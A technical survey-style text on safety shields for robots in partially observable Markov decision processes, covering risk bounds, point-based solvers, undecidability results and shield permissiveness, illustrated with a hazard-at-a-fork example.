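| Policy from now on | Risk if the hazard is left | Risk if it is right | Beliefs in "hazard left" where this policy is the best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0 | 1 | above 0.984 |
| Scan to a lead of two, "left" already leads by one | 0.0136 | 0.1411 | 0.824 to 0.984 |
| Scan to a lead of two, count even | 0.0361 | 0.0361 | 0.176 to 0.824 |
| Scan to a lead of two, "right" already leads by one | 0.1411 | 0.0136 | 0.016 to 0.176 |
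| Go left | 1 | 0 | below 0.016 |

Suppose the robot starts with a tip that the hazard is on the left with probability 0.7. No lead produces this belief, but the table still gives a bound of 0.0361. The exact minimal risk is 0.0326.

A shield can also run such a table as its fallback. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) describes the standard way to convert the table into a finite-state controller with one node for each alpha-vector. Each node specifies an action and the next node for each observation. The fork's controller has five nodes. When the shield blocks an action, it finds the node with the lowest risk at the current belief and imposes that node's action.

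### The backup at one belief

A backup improves the set Γ at one chosen belief b:

1. For each action a and observation o, compute the next belief.
2. Find the vector in Γ with the lowest risk at that next belief, and call it α with the subscript a,o.
3. For each action, build the alpha-vector of the policy that takes a and then continues with the policy chosen for whichever observation arrives:

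$$\alpha_a(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_o O(o \mid s',a)\, \alpha_{a,o}(s')$$

4. Add the new vector with the lowest risk at b to Γ.

Every vector has the value 1 at bad states. From the belief 0.7, a "left" reading after the action "scan" leads to the belief 0.955, where the best row in the table is the one with "left" ahead by one. A "right" reading leads to 0.206, where the best row is the even count. The new vector is (0.0257, 0.0561), which lowers the risk at 0.7 from 0.0361 to 0.0348. More backups at the beliefs that can follow 0.7 lower it to 0.0326.

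The new vector also belongs to a real policy, so U remains a safe bound after any number of backups in any order. The set can grow large, so solvers usually delete a vector if another has risks at least as low from every state.

The shield tests an action by adding its immediate risk to the average of U over the next beliefs. If Γ contains the vectors for the continuations of each of its policies, the best policy's next action at b has a tested risk of at most U(b). This prevents the mismatch between upper bounds that can leave a shield unable to certify any action.

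The first vectors can come from blind policies, which repeat one action regardless of the observations. At the fork, the vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 0) for the two branches and (1, 1) for scanning forever. If each round backs up the beliefs 0.1 and 0.9 and then 0.5, the bound at 0.5 falls to 0.109, 0.0489, 0.0383, 0.0365 and 0.0361 after successive rounds.

Starting from the "no risk" vector (0, 0) is unsafe because no policy at the fork has that vector. Three backups at the even belief, each replacing the previous vector, give (0.0297, 0.0297), the risk of failing within three scans. This is below the minimal risk of 0.0361 at the even belief but far above the minimal risk of 0.0014 at a lead of three, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Making h backups at every belief would give exactly the h-step minimal risk, which is a valid lower bound.

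### Choosing the beliefs

To decide where another backup would help, a solver also keeps lower bounds. It stores them as a list of beliefs with a value for each, starting with each state's risk in the fully visible system. It interpolates between these beliefs to get a lower bound at others, as on a grid, but the points are beliefs the search has visited.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) describes heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), one of the best-known point-based solvers. HSVI explores one path at a time from the starting belief, choosing the action with the best optimistic bound and the observation that leads to the widest gap between the two bounds. It then updates the bounds along the path. For risk, the optimistic bound is the lower one. If the chosen action is worse than it looks, exploring it raises its lower bound, and the search moves to another action.

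*A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (2025) describes the same kind of search for minimizing cost. It takes the upper bound from a controller's cost and notes that the solver MCVI estimates these costs by simulation. A shield that estimated risks by simulation would need to allow for sampling error, because an estimated alpha-vector can lie below the true risks.

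On the fork, HSVI without discounting never finishes its first path. The initial bounds are 0 and 0.5 at the even belief, and 0 and 0.1 after one "left". Scanning looks best at both beliefs. From the second, another "left" has probability 0.812 and leads to a gap of 0.0122, while a "right" has probability 0.178 and leads back to the even belief, where the gap is 0.5. Weighted by probability, the gaps are 0.0099 and 0.0891, so the search returns to the even belief. The bounds change only when the path ends, so the search repeats these choices forever.

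### Why discounting understates late failures

Most point-based solvers avoid endless paths by discounting, which multiplies a reward received t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. HSVI can then accept a wider gap between its bounds at each further step, so every path ends and the bounds provably converge. SARSOP, another widely used solver, also relies on discounting.

If the solver counts failures, discounting makes late ones look unlikely. With γ = 0.95, a failure that is certain to happen after 50 steps counts as 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077. A shield with λ = 0.1 would then allow a robot to enter a one-way corridor with a pit at the end. The effect at the fork is small because the runs are short, but discounting still lowers the computed minimal risk from 0.0361 to 0.0336.

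If the solver counts successes instead, the error has the opposite direction. Discounting understates the chance of reaching the goal and so overstates the risk. A lower bound on the discounted success is still a valid lower bound on the true one, but an upper bound may not be valid. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, used point-based solvers to approximate the highest probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula, such as "reach the exit with a good rock". Ho and colleagues later tested this approach with SARSOP, giving it 900 seconds per run:

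| Discount factor | Grid-av 20, success probability | Refuel 06, success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.155 to 0.212 | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.332 to 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 0.709 to 0.721 | 0.63 |
| 0.99999 | 0.781 to 0.782 | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 to 1 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| None (Ho and colleagues' solver) | 0.782 to 0.783 | 0.672 |

Strong discounting gives tight bounds around the wrong value, but the search stalls when there is almost no discounting. The best discount factor differs between the two models, and a designer wouldn't know it in advance.

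A discounted solver can still propose policies if their safety is checked separately. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) query the online planner DESPOT for actions after various histories and generalize the results into a finite-state controller. The model checker Storm then calculates the controller's exact, undiscounted probability of staying safe. If this probability is too low, the method looks for a failing path on which the controller departs from DESPOT's choice of action, and corrects the controller there. They prove that the discounted problem approaches the safety problem as γ tends to 1, but they ran DESPOT with γ = 0.95 and didn't calculate the resulting error. This error may produce a poor controller, but Storm's check prevents a false certificate. The check takes polynomial time because a fixed controller turns the POMDP into a finite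 Markov chain.

### Searching without a discount

Ho and colleagues adapted HSVI to the undiscounted probability of reaching a target. They compute a lower bound on the probability of success from alpha-vectors and an upper bound from a list of beliefs. The lower bound matters most for a shield because it gives an upper bound on the risk of failure.

The initial bounds come from blind policies and the fully visible system. The algorithm then explores paths as HSVI does, with several changes to deal with loops:

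- It merges equal beliefs, so that the explored part is a graph instead of a tree.
- Within a path, it avoids observations that lead back to a belief already on that path. At the fork, it would follow the second "left" instead of returning to the even belief.
- It favours actions and beliefs that it has rarely tried, since many actions in a loop have the same upper bound.
- It limits the length of a path and raises the limit when the bounds stop improving.

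Loops cause a second problem for the upper bound on success. Suppose the robot at the fork can also wait, and its success bound at the even belief is 1. Waiting leads back to the same belief, so it also appears to succeed with probability 1. A backup takes the best action's value, so it never lowers the bound, however poor the other actions are.

To fix this, the algorithm regularly recalculates the upper bounds over the whole explored graph. It keeps the bounds at the edge of the graph fixed, resets all the others to their lower bounds and repeats the updates until the values stop rising. This prevents waiting from sustaining a high value by itself. Once the search has explored enough of the fork, the bound settles at 0.9639, the true probability of getting past.

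The soundness proof starts by showing that the initial bounds lie on the correct sides of the true value. A backup keeps them there because it adds the alpha-vector of a real policy to the lower bound and computes the new upper bound by averaging valid ones. The recalculation also keeps the upper bounds valid, because a run either reaches the target inside the explored graph or leaves through its edge, where the upper bounds already hold. This last step requires the updates to converge. If they stop early, the values may still be too low to be upper bounds on success, although this doesn't affect the alpha-vectors that a shield uses to allow actions.

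Ho and colleagues prove convergence only for the lower bound on success, and they do not give a rate. They assume that some optimal policy needs only finite memory and that the search never excludes an action. Under these assumptions, the search eventually explores every belief within any given depth, and the lower bound approaches the true maximum. The upper bound may never converge, so the algorithm can find an optimal policy without being able to confirm that it is optimal.

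### Benchmarks and later improvements

The experiments ran for up to two hours per model on one processor core. The table compares the bounds with the lower bounds from Andriushchenko and colleagues' combination of Storm and PAYNT.

| Model | Success probability, Ho and colleagues | Time | Beliefs | Storm with PAYNT | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-av 4 | 0.928 | under 1 s | 194 | at least 0.928 | 87 s |
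| Grid-av 20 | 0.782 to 0.783 | 33 s | 12,000 | at least 0.667 | 1,986 s |
| Rocks 12 | 0.75 | 2.8 s | 770 | at least 0.75 | 5.6 s |
| Refuel 08 | 0.445 to 0.446 | 20 s | 3,700 | at least 0.445 | 91 s |
| Refuel 20 | 0.328 to 0.999 | 1,356 s | 32,000 | at least 0.204 | 937 s |
| Drone 4-1 | 0.884 to 0.957 | 7,200 s | 51,000 | at least 0.890 | 427 s |

Choosing beliefs carefully greatly reduces the computation needed. On Grid-av 4, Storm alone needed 10 million beliefs to reach the same lower bound. Having both bounds also helps, since the combined tools often found a nearly optimal policy within minutes but kept running because they couldn't verify that it was nearly optimal.

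The drone models remained difficult. If every drone run that misses its goal again counts as a failure, the best bounds from the tested tools put the minimal risk on Drone 4-1 between 0.058 and 0.110. This range is much narrower than the one from Storm's cut-offs, but it contains 0.1, so a shield with λ = 0.1 still couldn't determine whether to let the drone start. Ho and colleagues started from blind policies, which gave an initial success bound of 0 on most models, so they suggest starting from PAYNT's policies instead.

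*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) tightens the bounds from the fully visible system by assuming that the agent learns each state two steps late instead of one, and uses the resulting bounds to start SARSOP. In a shield, this would raise the lower bound on risk, which would help the shield block actions that are certain to exceed the risk limit. Like the one-step delay, the two-step delay wouldn't help at the fork.

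Fijalkow and colleagues found an algorithm whose two bounds are certain to meet for one class of POMDPs. In this class, an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation. The class includes the fork and the similar "Tiger" problem, in which an agent listens at two doors before opening one. The algorithm's running time is triply exponential, so its value is mainly theoretical for now.

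### From reaching a goal to staying safe

A solver for reaching goals counts a robot that waits forever as a failure, so its risk bound is safe but unnecessarily high wherever waiting is harmless. A direct search for the minimal risk avoids this if Γ includes policies that stay safe without finishing. The blind policy "wait" has the alpha-vector (0, 0), which is correct here. More generally, the support-based methods for zero-risk shields find sets of states from which a single policy is certain to stay safe. That policy's vector is 0 on the set and at most 1 elsewhere, so its risk at a belief is at most the probability that the belief assigns outside the set. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* uses the same idea to end a search at beliefs that assign almost all their probability to such a set.

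Chakraborty and colleagues state that if any policy keeps the risk strictly below a threshold, some finite-memory policy does too. A finite alpha-vector can therefore certify every such threshold. Their proof wrongly assumes that a run which stays safe forever must reach a belief from which safety is certain. *Decisiveness* gives a counterexample in which the agent becomes ever more confident that it is in a harmless state but never rules out a dangerous one. The theorem still holds because the agent reaches beliefs from which safety is as close to certain as required, and it can switch to a finite-memory policy there.

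Their experiments show how much the starting policies matter. In 20 random grids, a robot had to avoid holes forever without being able to tell the safe cells apart. Storm explored between 3 and 18 million beliefs per grid on average, depending on the grid's size, and reported a safety probability of 0 every time because its cut-off policies didn't keep the robot safe. PAYNT found controllers with a safety probability above 0.5 in 19 of the 20 grids, in about 0.01 seconds or less. Each controller had a single memory state, so it repeated one action. Using such blind policies at the cut-offs would therefore have given Storm useful bounds.

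Chakraborty and colleagues' own method exceeded a safety probability of 0.5 in only eight of these grids. It did better when a controller needed a long memory. In a corridor where the robot must go right 50 times and then down, it produced a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none in ten minutes. A safety probability of 0.5 still leaves a risk ten times the fork's threshold of 0.05, so we can infer little from these results about how quickly the method could certify a strict shield.

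### Barrier functions over beliefs

Instead of collecting policies, a designer can look for a single function that separates safe beliefs from unsafe ones. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, adapt barrier certificates, which control engineers use to prove that a system never enters a forbidden region. A belief is unsafe here if it assigns more than λ to unsafe states. The certificate is a function B of time and belief that meets three conditions:

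- B is negative at the starting belief.
- B is positive at every unsafe belief at a chosen time τ.
- B never increases from one step to the next, whatever the action and observation.

If such a function exists, the belief can't be unsafe at time τ. The belief update is a ratio of polynomials, so sum-of-squares programming, a standard optimization method, can search for a polynomial B. Ahmadi and colleagues also give a version for a fixed policy.

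This certificate doesn't bound V(b). It concerns one point in time and, like Wang's requirement, has to hold after every sequence of observations. If the robot notices failures, the fork therefore has no certificate for any λ below 1. If failures are silent and permanent, a certificate for a fixed policy does bound the probability that the policy has failed by time τ. But the certificate can still be too strict. Suppose the robot scans until one side leads by two and never learns how the run turned out. After the readings left, right, left and left, it goes right, and the probability that it has failed is then 0.0511. So no certificate exists for λ = 0.05 and τ = 5, even though the policy's total risk is 0.0361.

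An inductive upper bound, which limits only the average over observations, would give a shield what it needs. It is a nonnegative function U for which, at every belief, some action a satisfies

$$r(b,a) + \sum_o P(o, \text{no failure} \mid b,a)\, U(b') \le U(b)$$

The argument for the limit of the h-step values also shows that U(b) is at least V(b). The minimum over the five alpha-vectors at the fork is one such function U. A polynomial could be another, but Ahmadi and colleagues' programs don't search for functions that meet this condition.

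## What can still be decided when exact analysis is undecidable

At the fork, the upper and lower bounds on risk are equal. On harder models, they still differed after hours of computation, and faster programs can't always close the gap. Some of the questions a shield's decisions depend on are undecidable, so no algorithm answers them correctly for every POMDP. How much a shield can still certify depends on whether the system only has to avoid bad states or also has to reach a goal.

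### Thresholds that no algorithm can test

No algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 2003 that even approximating the highest probability is impossible in general. A stronger result, which Fijalkow and colleagues trace to earlier work by Condon and Lipton, is that no algorithm can always tell whether the highest probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when it is guaranteed to be one or the other.

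Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give the result not just for 2/3 and 1/3 but for "at least 1 − ε" against "at most ε", with any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. It follows that no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than 0.5, which a program could guarantee by always answering 0.5. They also note that threshold questions stay undecidable even if the agent may use only finite memory.

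These results come from probabilistic automata, which read a word letter by letter and move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. Such an automaton is a POMDP in which the agent observes nothing. The letters are the agent's actions, and a word is a plan fixed in advance. Acceptance becomes reaching a goal if we add an action "stop" that leads from accepting states to the goal and from all others to a dead end. An algorithm that decides whether the goal can be reached with probability above a threshold would then also decide whether some word is accepted with probability above that threshold, which is undecidable.

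The corresponding result for safety matters most for a shield. *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol, 2011) proves that, for every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm can decide whether some infinite word keeps a probabilistic automaton in safe states forever with probability above the threshold. In terms of risk, this means that whether V(b) < λ is undecidable.

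Their proof uses Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle. Each letter carries an upper and a lower string of digits, and the puzzle is to find a finite sequence of letters whose upper strings, joined together, equal the lower ones. The construction goes roughly like this:

1. One automaton stores the upper string as a probability, and another stores the lower string. In base 10, the string 12 becomes 0.21, and appending a 3 gives 0.3 + 0.21/10 = 0.321. Random moves between two states can carry out this update. Each letter also ends the run with probability 1/2, which halves the stored value.
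2. The agent can declare the puzzle solved. A coin toss between the first automaton and the second with its outcomes reversed then gives a safety probability of 1/2 + d, where d is half the difference between the stored values. Swapping the roles gives 1/2 − d.
3. If the agent has to survive both tests, its safety probability is (1/2 + d)(1/2 − d) = 1/4 − d². This is highest when the strings match.
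4. A second coin toss decides between these tests and a small chance of safety that the agent gets only if it declares a solution. This bonus shrinks so fast with the length of the word that it never makes up for a mismatch.

An agent that never declares a solution to the puzzle stays safe with probability exactly 1/8, and it can do better only by declaring a correct one. Presenting the puzzle only some of the time, and guaranteeing safety otherwise, can raise this probability to any higher threshold. For a risk limit of λ = 0.05, the agent faces the puzzle with probability about 0.057. Its minimal risk is then exactly 0.05 if the puzzle has no solution, and slightly lower if it has one.

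The shield's test differs slightly because it also allows an action whose risk equals λ. This makes the test easy on these instances, because never declaring a solution has a risk of exactly 0.05. But a variant makes the test hard too, because the puzzle is also undecidable for infinite sequences of letters, and an automaton can store an infinite string if the first digit counts most. Without the bonus, the safety probability 1/4 − d² reaches 1/4 if and only if an infinite match exists.

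In each string automaton, fewer than one run in a million continues past 20 letters, so a program could approximate the minimal risk well by trying all words of moderate length. The difficulty comes from the exact comparison, not from long runs, because the program still couldn't distinguish a risk of 0.05 from one just below it.

### The extremes are decidable

The problem is easier when the risk threshold is 0 or 1. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) studied whether the minimal risk is 0 and whether it is below 1. Both questions are EXPTIME-complete, so answering them takes exponential time in the worst case.

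The minimal risk is below 1 exactly if the agent has some chance of reaching, without failing first, a state from which some policy is certain to stay safe. The agent doesn't have to know that it has reached such a state. Suppose a robot moves to one of two cells that look the same, each with probability 0.5. One is safe forever and the other eventually drops the robot into a pit, so the risk is 0.5. But the graph of belief supports contains only a loop at "either cell" and an exit to the pit, so a program that treated this graph as an ordinary MDP would compute a risk of 1. Belief supports are enough to test whether the risk is zero, but they can give wrong answers to other questions about risk.

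The next table compares the two requirements.

| Question about the best policy | Staying safe for ever | Reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Can the probability be exactly 1? | decidable in exponential time | decidable in exponential time |
| Can it come arbitrarily close to 1? | same answer as the row above | undecidable |
| Can it be above 0? | decidable in exponential time | decidable by a graph search |
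| Can it exceed a given threshold between 0 and 1? | undecidable | undecidable |
| Can an algorithm approximate it to any precision? | yes | no |

### Approximating the minimal risk

The last row is the important one for a shield. The finite-horizon values V_h are lower bounds that converge to V. The approximation also requires a sequence of upper bounds that decreases to V.

A theorem about average rewards supplies it. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, consider an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an infinite run. They prove that for every ε > 0, some policy with finitely many memory states comes within ε of the best possible average. (Remembering only the last k steps isn't enough in general, however large k is.)

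This applies to safety if the agent gets a reward of 1 in every safe state and 0 in every bad one. Runs never leave a bad state, so a run that fails has a long-run average reward of 0, however late it fails, and a run that never fails has an average of 1. A policy's expected average is therefore its probability of staying safe, and the best possible value is 1 − V(b). This gives another proof of Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem that finite-memory policies come arbitrarily close to the minimal risk.

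A program can list these policies one after another, compute the exact risk of each and keep the lowest. At the fork, a controller with one node achieves a risk of 0.5, one with three nodes achieves 0.109, and one with five nodes achieves the minimum of 0.0361. If the program also computes V_h for growing h, it can stop once V_h and the lowest risk found are within ε of each other, which the theorem guarantees will happen. This method is impractical because three actions, two readings and five nodes already give about 2.4 billion controllers, so real tools need a more efficient search.

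*Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* reaches the same conclusion by stopping its search at beliefs that assign probability at least 1 − ε to a permanently safe set of states, which lowers the computed risk by at most ε. At the fork with ε = 0.01, the search can stop at a lead of three, where the robot's belief is 0.9986. The paper proves that with this stopping rule every run ends in failure or at a belief that counts as safe, so the bounds meet.

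A shield can also avoid the undecidable threshold test by approximating an action's risk, provided the designer accepts a small tolerance ε. It narrows the upper and lower bounds on the risk until they differ by at most ε, then allows the action if the upper bound is at most λ and blocks it otherwise. This procedure always finishes. With λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, every allowed action has a risk of at most 0.05, and any action blocked unnecessarily has a risk between 0.049 and 0.05.

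### When the system must also reach a goal

Suppose now that the robot must get safely past with probability at least 1 − λ, so standing still forever counts as a failure. Half of the argument still works. If the goal is permanent and gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0, the theorem on average rewards shows that finite-memory policies come arbitrarily close to the highest success probability. A program can therefore compute lower bounds that converge to that probability.

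No algorithm can compute upper bounds that converge to the highest success probability for every POMDP. Combined with the lower bounds, they would approximate that probability, which is impossible in general. Existing upper bounds, such as the one from full observability, are good for some models but don't always converge to it.

For a shield with unlimited computing time, this leaves the following verdicts:

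| True probability of failure after the action | If failure means entering a bad state | If failure means not reaching the goal safely |
|---|---|---|
| Below λ | allow | allow |
| Above λ | block, with proof that the risk is too high | the same in some models, no verdict in others |
| Exactly λ | allow if some finite-memory policy achieves it, otherwise no verdict | allow if some finite-memory policy achieves it, otherwise no verdict |

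A shield that blocks undecided actions stays sound in every cell of the table. In the right-hand column, though, the designer loses the ability to tell whether an action is too dangerous or the shield hasn't found a safe enough policy yet. The tolerance ε doesn't help, because the gap between the bounds may never shrink to that size.

If the robot has to finish within a fixed number of steps, the tree of possible futures is finite, so a program can compute the success probability exactly. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general fixed-horizon problem of maximizing reward is PSPACE-complete. Solving it needs only a moderate amount of memory, but the known algorithms take exponential time.

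### Convergence doesn't give a time limit

Even where the bounds converge, a shield with one second to decide may be far from the truth. Convergence means only that the gap becomes small at some point. For the minimal risk, the proof in *Decisiveness* does yield a depth that is always sufficient. If the POMDP has n states and ν is its smallest positive transition probability, let

$$\beta = (1-\varepsilon)\,\min\!\Big(\nu,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\Big)^{2^{\,n+1}}$$

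At every belief that the algorithm doesn't count as safe, every policy fails within the next 2ⁿ⁺¹ actions with probability at least β, so unfinished runs become rarer at a known rate. But for the fork, with n = 4, ν = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, β is about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁴. For this bound to guarantee that at most 1 percent of runs are unfinished, a program would have to look more than 10⁸⁵ actions ahead, yet five beliefs are enough to solve the fork exactly. The formula covers the worst POMDP of a given size, so it doesn't predict how long a particular one will take.

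For goals, no algorithm can compute a time limit, however large, that guarantees the lower bound on the chance of success is within 0.1 of the true value. If one could, running the computation for that long and checking whether the lower bound is above 1/2 would distinguish a chance above 2/3 from one below 1/3, which no algorithm can do.

The exact threshold test for risk has a similar problem. If a program could compute in advance how close a given POMDP's minimal risk can come to λ without equalling it, approximating the risk more finely than that would settle the strict question. But in the puzzle instances, the distance from the threshold depends on the length of the shortest solution, which no program can bound in advance. A designer's best evidence is therefore the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the risk in the model at hand.

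### POMDPs in which the state determines what follows

Some restricted classes of POMDPs do allow upper and lower bounds on the chance of success that converge. Fijalkow and colleagues studied one such class, which they call posterior-deterministic POMDPs, where the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. The fork belongs to this class.

The fork POMDP is posterior-deterministic because the hazard doesn't move and the robot notices any failure. If the hazard is on the left and the robot gets a reading, the hazard is still on the left. If the robot notices a failure, the next state is the failure state. The readings can be arbitrarily noisy. But if a failed scan gave no sign, "hazard left, scan, reading left" could lead either to the same state or to failure, and the POMDP would no longer be posterior-deterministic. The same would happen if the hazard sometimes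 switched sides unseen.

A more practical example from this class is a drone that sees its own position but doesn't know which of three wind models is correct. The wind model never changes, so what the drone learns about it never goes out of date. In every system in this class, the number of states the agent considers possible never grows. The proof uses this to show that an agent that can stay somewhere forever either learns what it needs with growing confidence or reaches only finitely many beliefs. It is not known whether there is an algorithm much faster than the triply exponential one.

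### POMDPs that sometimes reveal the state

Another approach uses revealing POMDPs, in which the system has a positive probability, whenever it enters a state, of sending a signal that identifies that state with certainty. From time to time, the belief therefore collapses to a single state, which removes the uncertainty that had built up.

Belly and colleagues first showed that, for these POMDPs, one can decide whether a policy can succeed with probability 1 for parity objectives, a broad class of requirements that includes staying safe, reaching a goal and returning to a charging station again and again. In general POMDPs, this question is undecidable for parity objectives. *Revealing POMDPs* then proved that the highest success probability can be approximated in exponential time for all of these objectives. It also showed that if policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to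 1, some policy succeeds with probability 1.

*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) extends this to long-run average rewards and shows that approximating the best average to within any fixed error below 1/2 requires exponential time. The proof uses the reward of 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones. It starts from a POMDP in which the question is whether some policy is certain to stay safe, then adds signals that reveal the state and transitions that restart the run. If a perfectly safe policy exists, the best average is 1. If not, every restart brings another chance of failure, so every policy eventually fails and the average is 0. An algorithm that approximates the average with error below 1/2 would therefore determine whether a perfectly safe policy exists.

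The fork isn't revealing, since both readings are possible whichever side the hazard is on. It would become revealing if one successful scan in a thousand showed the hazard's position beyond doubt. This would lower the minimal risk only from 0.03606 to 0.03601. So whether a model is revealing can depend on a detail that hardly affects the risk, and a designer shouldn't add such a signal unless the real sensor produces it. Asadi and colleagues note that revealing POMDPs arise more naturally from sensors that sometimes report nothing but never report anything false.

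| Class | Condition | Contains the fork? | Highest probability of reaching a goal | Time of the known algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All POMDPs | none | yes | converging bounds from below only | no computable limit |
| Deterministic | only the starting state is uncertain | no | exact | exponential |
| Posterior-deterministic | state, action and observation determine the next state | yes | any precision | triply exponential |
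| Revealing | every visited state may identify itself | no | any precision | exponential |

Bovy and colleagues prove that maximizing reward over a fixed number of steps is still PSPACE-hard in revealing POMDPs, where the state is occasionally revealed. The state may not be revealed within those steps, and a policy has to handle that case as it would in any other POMDP.

The problem becomes easier if the sensor shows either the exact state or nothing. The agent's belief then depends only on the last state it saw and its actions since. A best policy fits in a table indexed by that state, the time of the sighting and the current time. For 100 states and 50 steps, the table has at most 250,000 entries. Finding the best table is still NP-complete, but checking the risk of a proposed one takes polynomial time, so a shield could use such a table as a certified fallback.

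## Keeping the risk of the whole run below the threshold

Even a shield that uses the exact risk of every action can let a robot fail with near certainty. At the fork with λ = 0.05, the shield allows "scan" at every belief, because the action risk of scanning never exceeds 0.0361. A robot that keeps scanning has failed with probability 0.059 after six scans and 0.634 after a hundred. Each of the shield's tests is correct, but Q(b,a) assumes that the robot follows the safest policy after a, and this robot scans again instead.

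Relative thresholds have the same gap. Heck and colleagues give an example with three dangers in a row, each of which causes failure with probability 0.1. The agent can avoid the first two but not the third, so the minimal risk is 0.1 throughout. Running into the first danger raises the risk to 0.19, so a shield that permits risk up to double the minimum allows it. The shield allows the second danger for the same reason, and an agent that runs into both has a total risk of 0.271.

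If the number of steps is fixed, a designer can multiply per-step safety probabilities, as some shields for uncertain perception do. An open-ended run has no fixed number of steps, so the shield has to track the risk the agent has already added.

### When the belief itself is above the threshold

The opposite problem also occurs: a run can reach a belief whose minimal risk exceeds λ although every earlier choice was acceptable. Suppose the robot at the fork starts with a tip that is right 90 percent of the time, so that its belief is the same as at a lead of one, and suppose λ = 0.03. Scanning passes the test with a risk of 0.0263. That figure is an average over what can happen next:

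$$0.0263 = 0.01 + 0.812 \times 0.0122 + 0.178 \times 0.0361$$

If the reading contradicts the tip, the robot is back at the even belief, where no policy has a risk below 0.0361.

The shield should then impose the next action of its safest known policy, here "scan", and exempt that action from the threshold test. Blocking everything would leave the run stuck without making it any safer. The exemption also costs nothing, because the original 0.0263 already includes the unlucky reading and the scans that follow it. The threshold limits the probability of failure as judged before the run, and some runs will go worse than the average. (A designer who needs every belief to stay below λ needs the stricter kind of requirement that Wang studied.)

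*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses the same fallback in systems with visible states, taking the action with the lowest estimated risk when the remaining risk allowance is below the estimated minimum. Letting the agent choose any action within some margin of the safest is different, because a riskier choice adds risk that the earlier average didn't include.

### No shield is both fully safe and fully permissive

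Ideally, a shield would keep every agent's total risk within λ and never interfere with an agent that is already safe. Heck and colleagues define these two properties for systems with visible states:

- *Strong safety*: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy reaches a bad state with probability at most λ.
- *Strong permissiveness*: if a policy already has a total risk of at most λ, the shield never changes any of its choices.

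For λ = 0, a shield can have both properties by allowing the actions that keep the minimal risk at zero. For every λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system for which no shield has both.

The proof uses an example with λ = 0.5. From the starting state, a coin toss sends the agent to a left or right room, and the agent can tell which room it is in. Each room has a safe action and one that is certain to fail. The remaining two states are the bad state and a safe final state.

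1. An agent that takes the failing action in the left room and the safe one in the right room has a total risk of 0.5. A strongly permissive shield must therefore allow the failing action in the left room.
2. An agent that does the reverse also has a total risk of 0.5, so the shield must allow the failing action in the right room too.
3. An agent that takes the failing action in both rooms now passes the shield unchanged and fails with probability 1.

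For other thresholds, Heck and colleagues adjust the probabilities so that the same argument applies. Total risk depends on what the agent would have done in the room it didn't enter. The history of one run contains no information about that, so more computing power doesn't help.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield has to assume something about the paths that the run didn't take. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It adds up how far each choice so far has exceeded the minimal risk, and weights each excess by the probability Pₖ of the history up to that step:

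$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_k P_k\,\big(Q(s_k,a_k) - V(s_k)\big)$$

The optimistic shield allows a choice as long as this sum is at most λ minus the minimal risk at the start. It is strongly permissive, but it guarantees only that, for each single path, some safe policy would have made the same choices. In the example with two rooms, it allows both failing actions, since each contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

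Weak safety can guarantee very little. Suppose the optimistic shield works on the beliefs of the fork with λ = 0.05, and the robot's policy is to scan forever. With probability 0.176, the second reading contradicts the first. Every continuation from there is so improbable that its weighted excesses never add up to the available 0.0139, so the shield never intervenes, and the robot scans until it fails. These runs alone give a total risk of at least 0.176.

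The *pessimistic* shield treats the other paths as having the highest possible risk. It starts from the highest risk that any policy could have and subtracts the safety that the agent's choices so far have guaranteed. It allows only the safest actions until the result is at most λ. This shield is strongly safe. It is also weakly permissive, meaning that it blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy would have acted the same way so far. At the fork, it allows only the safest policy, because the worst policy fails with certainty from any belief and no single path is probable enough to rule out a total risk above 0.05.

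A *saturated* shield lies between these two. It is strongly safe, and allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. The two-room example has many saturated shields. One permits the failing action only in the left room, another only in the right room, and others permit it in both rooms with probabilities that add up to at most 1. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm.

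The construction builds the shield step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. It takes pairs of a history and a choice from a log of the agent's behaviour, and adds a pair if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still has a total risk of at most the threshold λ. The order matters because adding a useless pair early can leave too little of the allowed risk to add a useful one later.

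The shield can also grow while the agent is running, provided that it changes only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, each run would add the action that fails in whichever room it had reached, left or right, and the agent would fail every time even though each version of the shield would be safe on its own.

### What the experiments found

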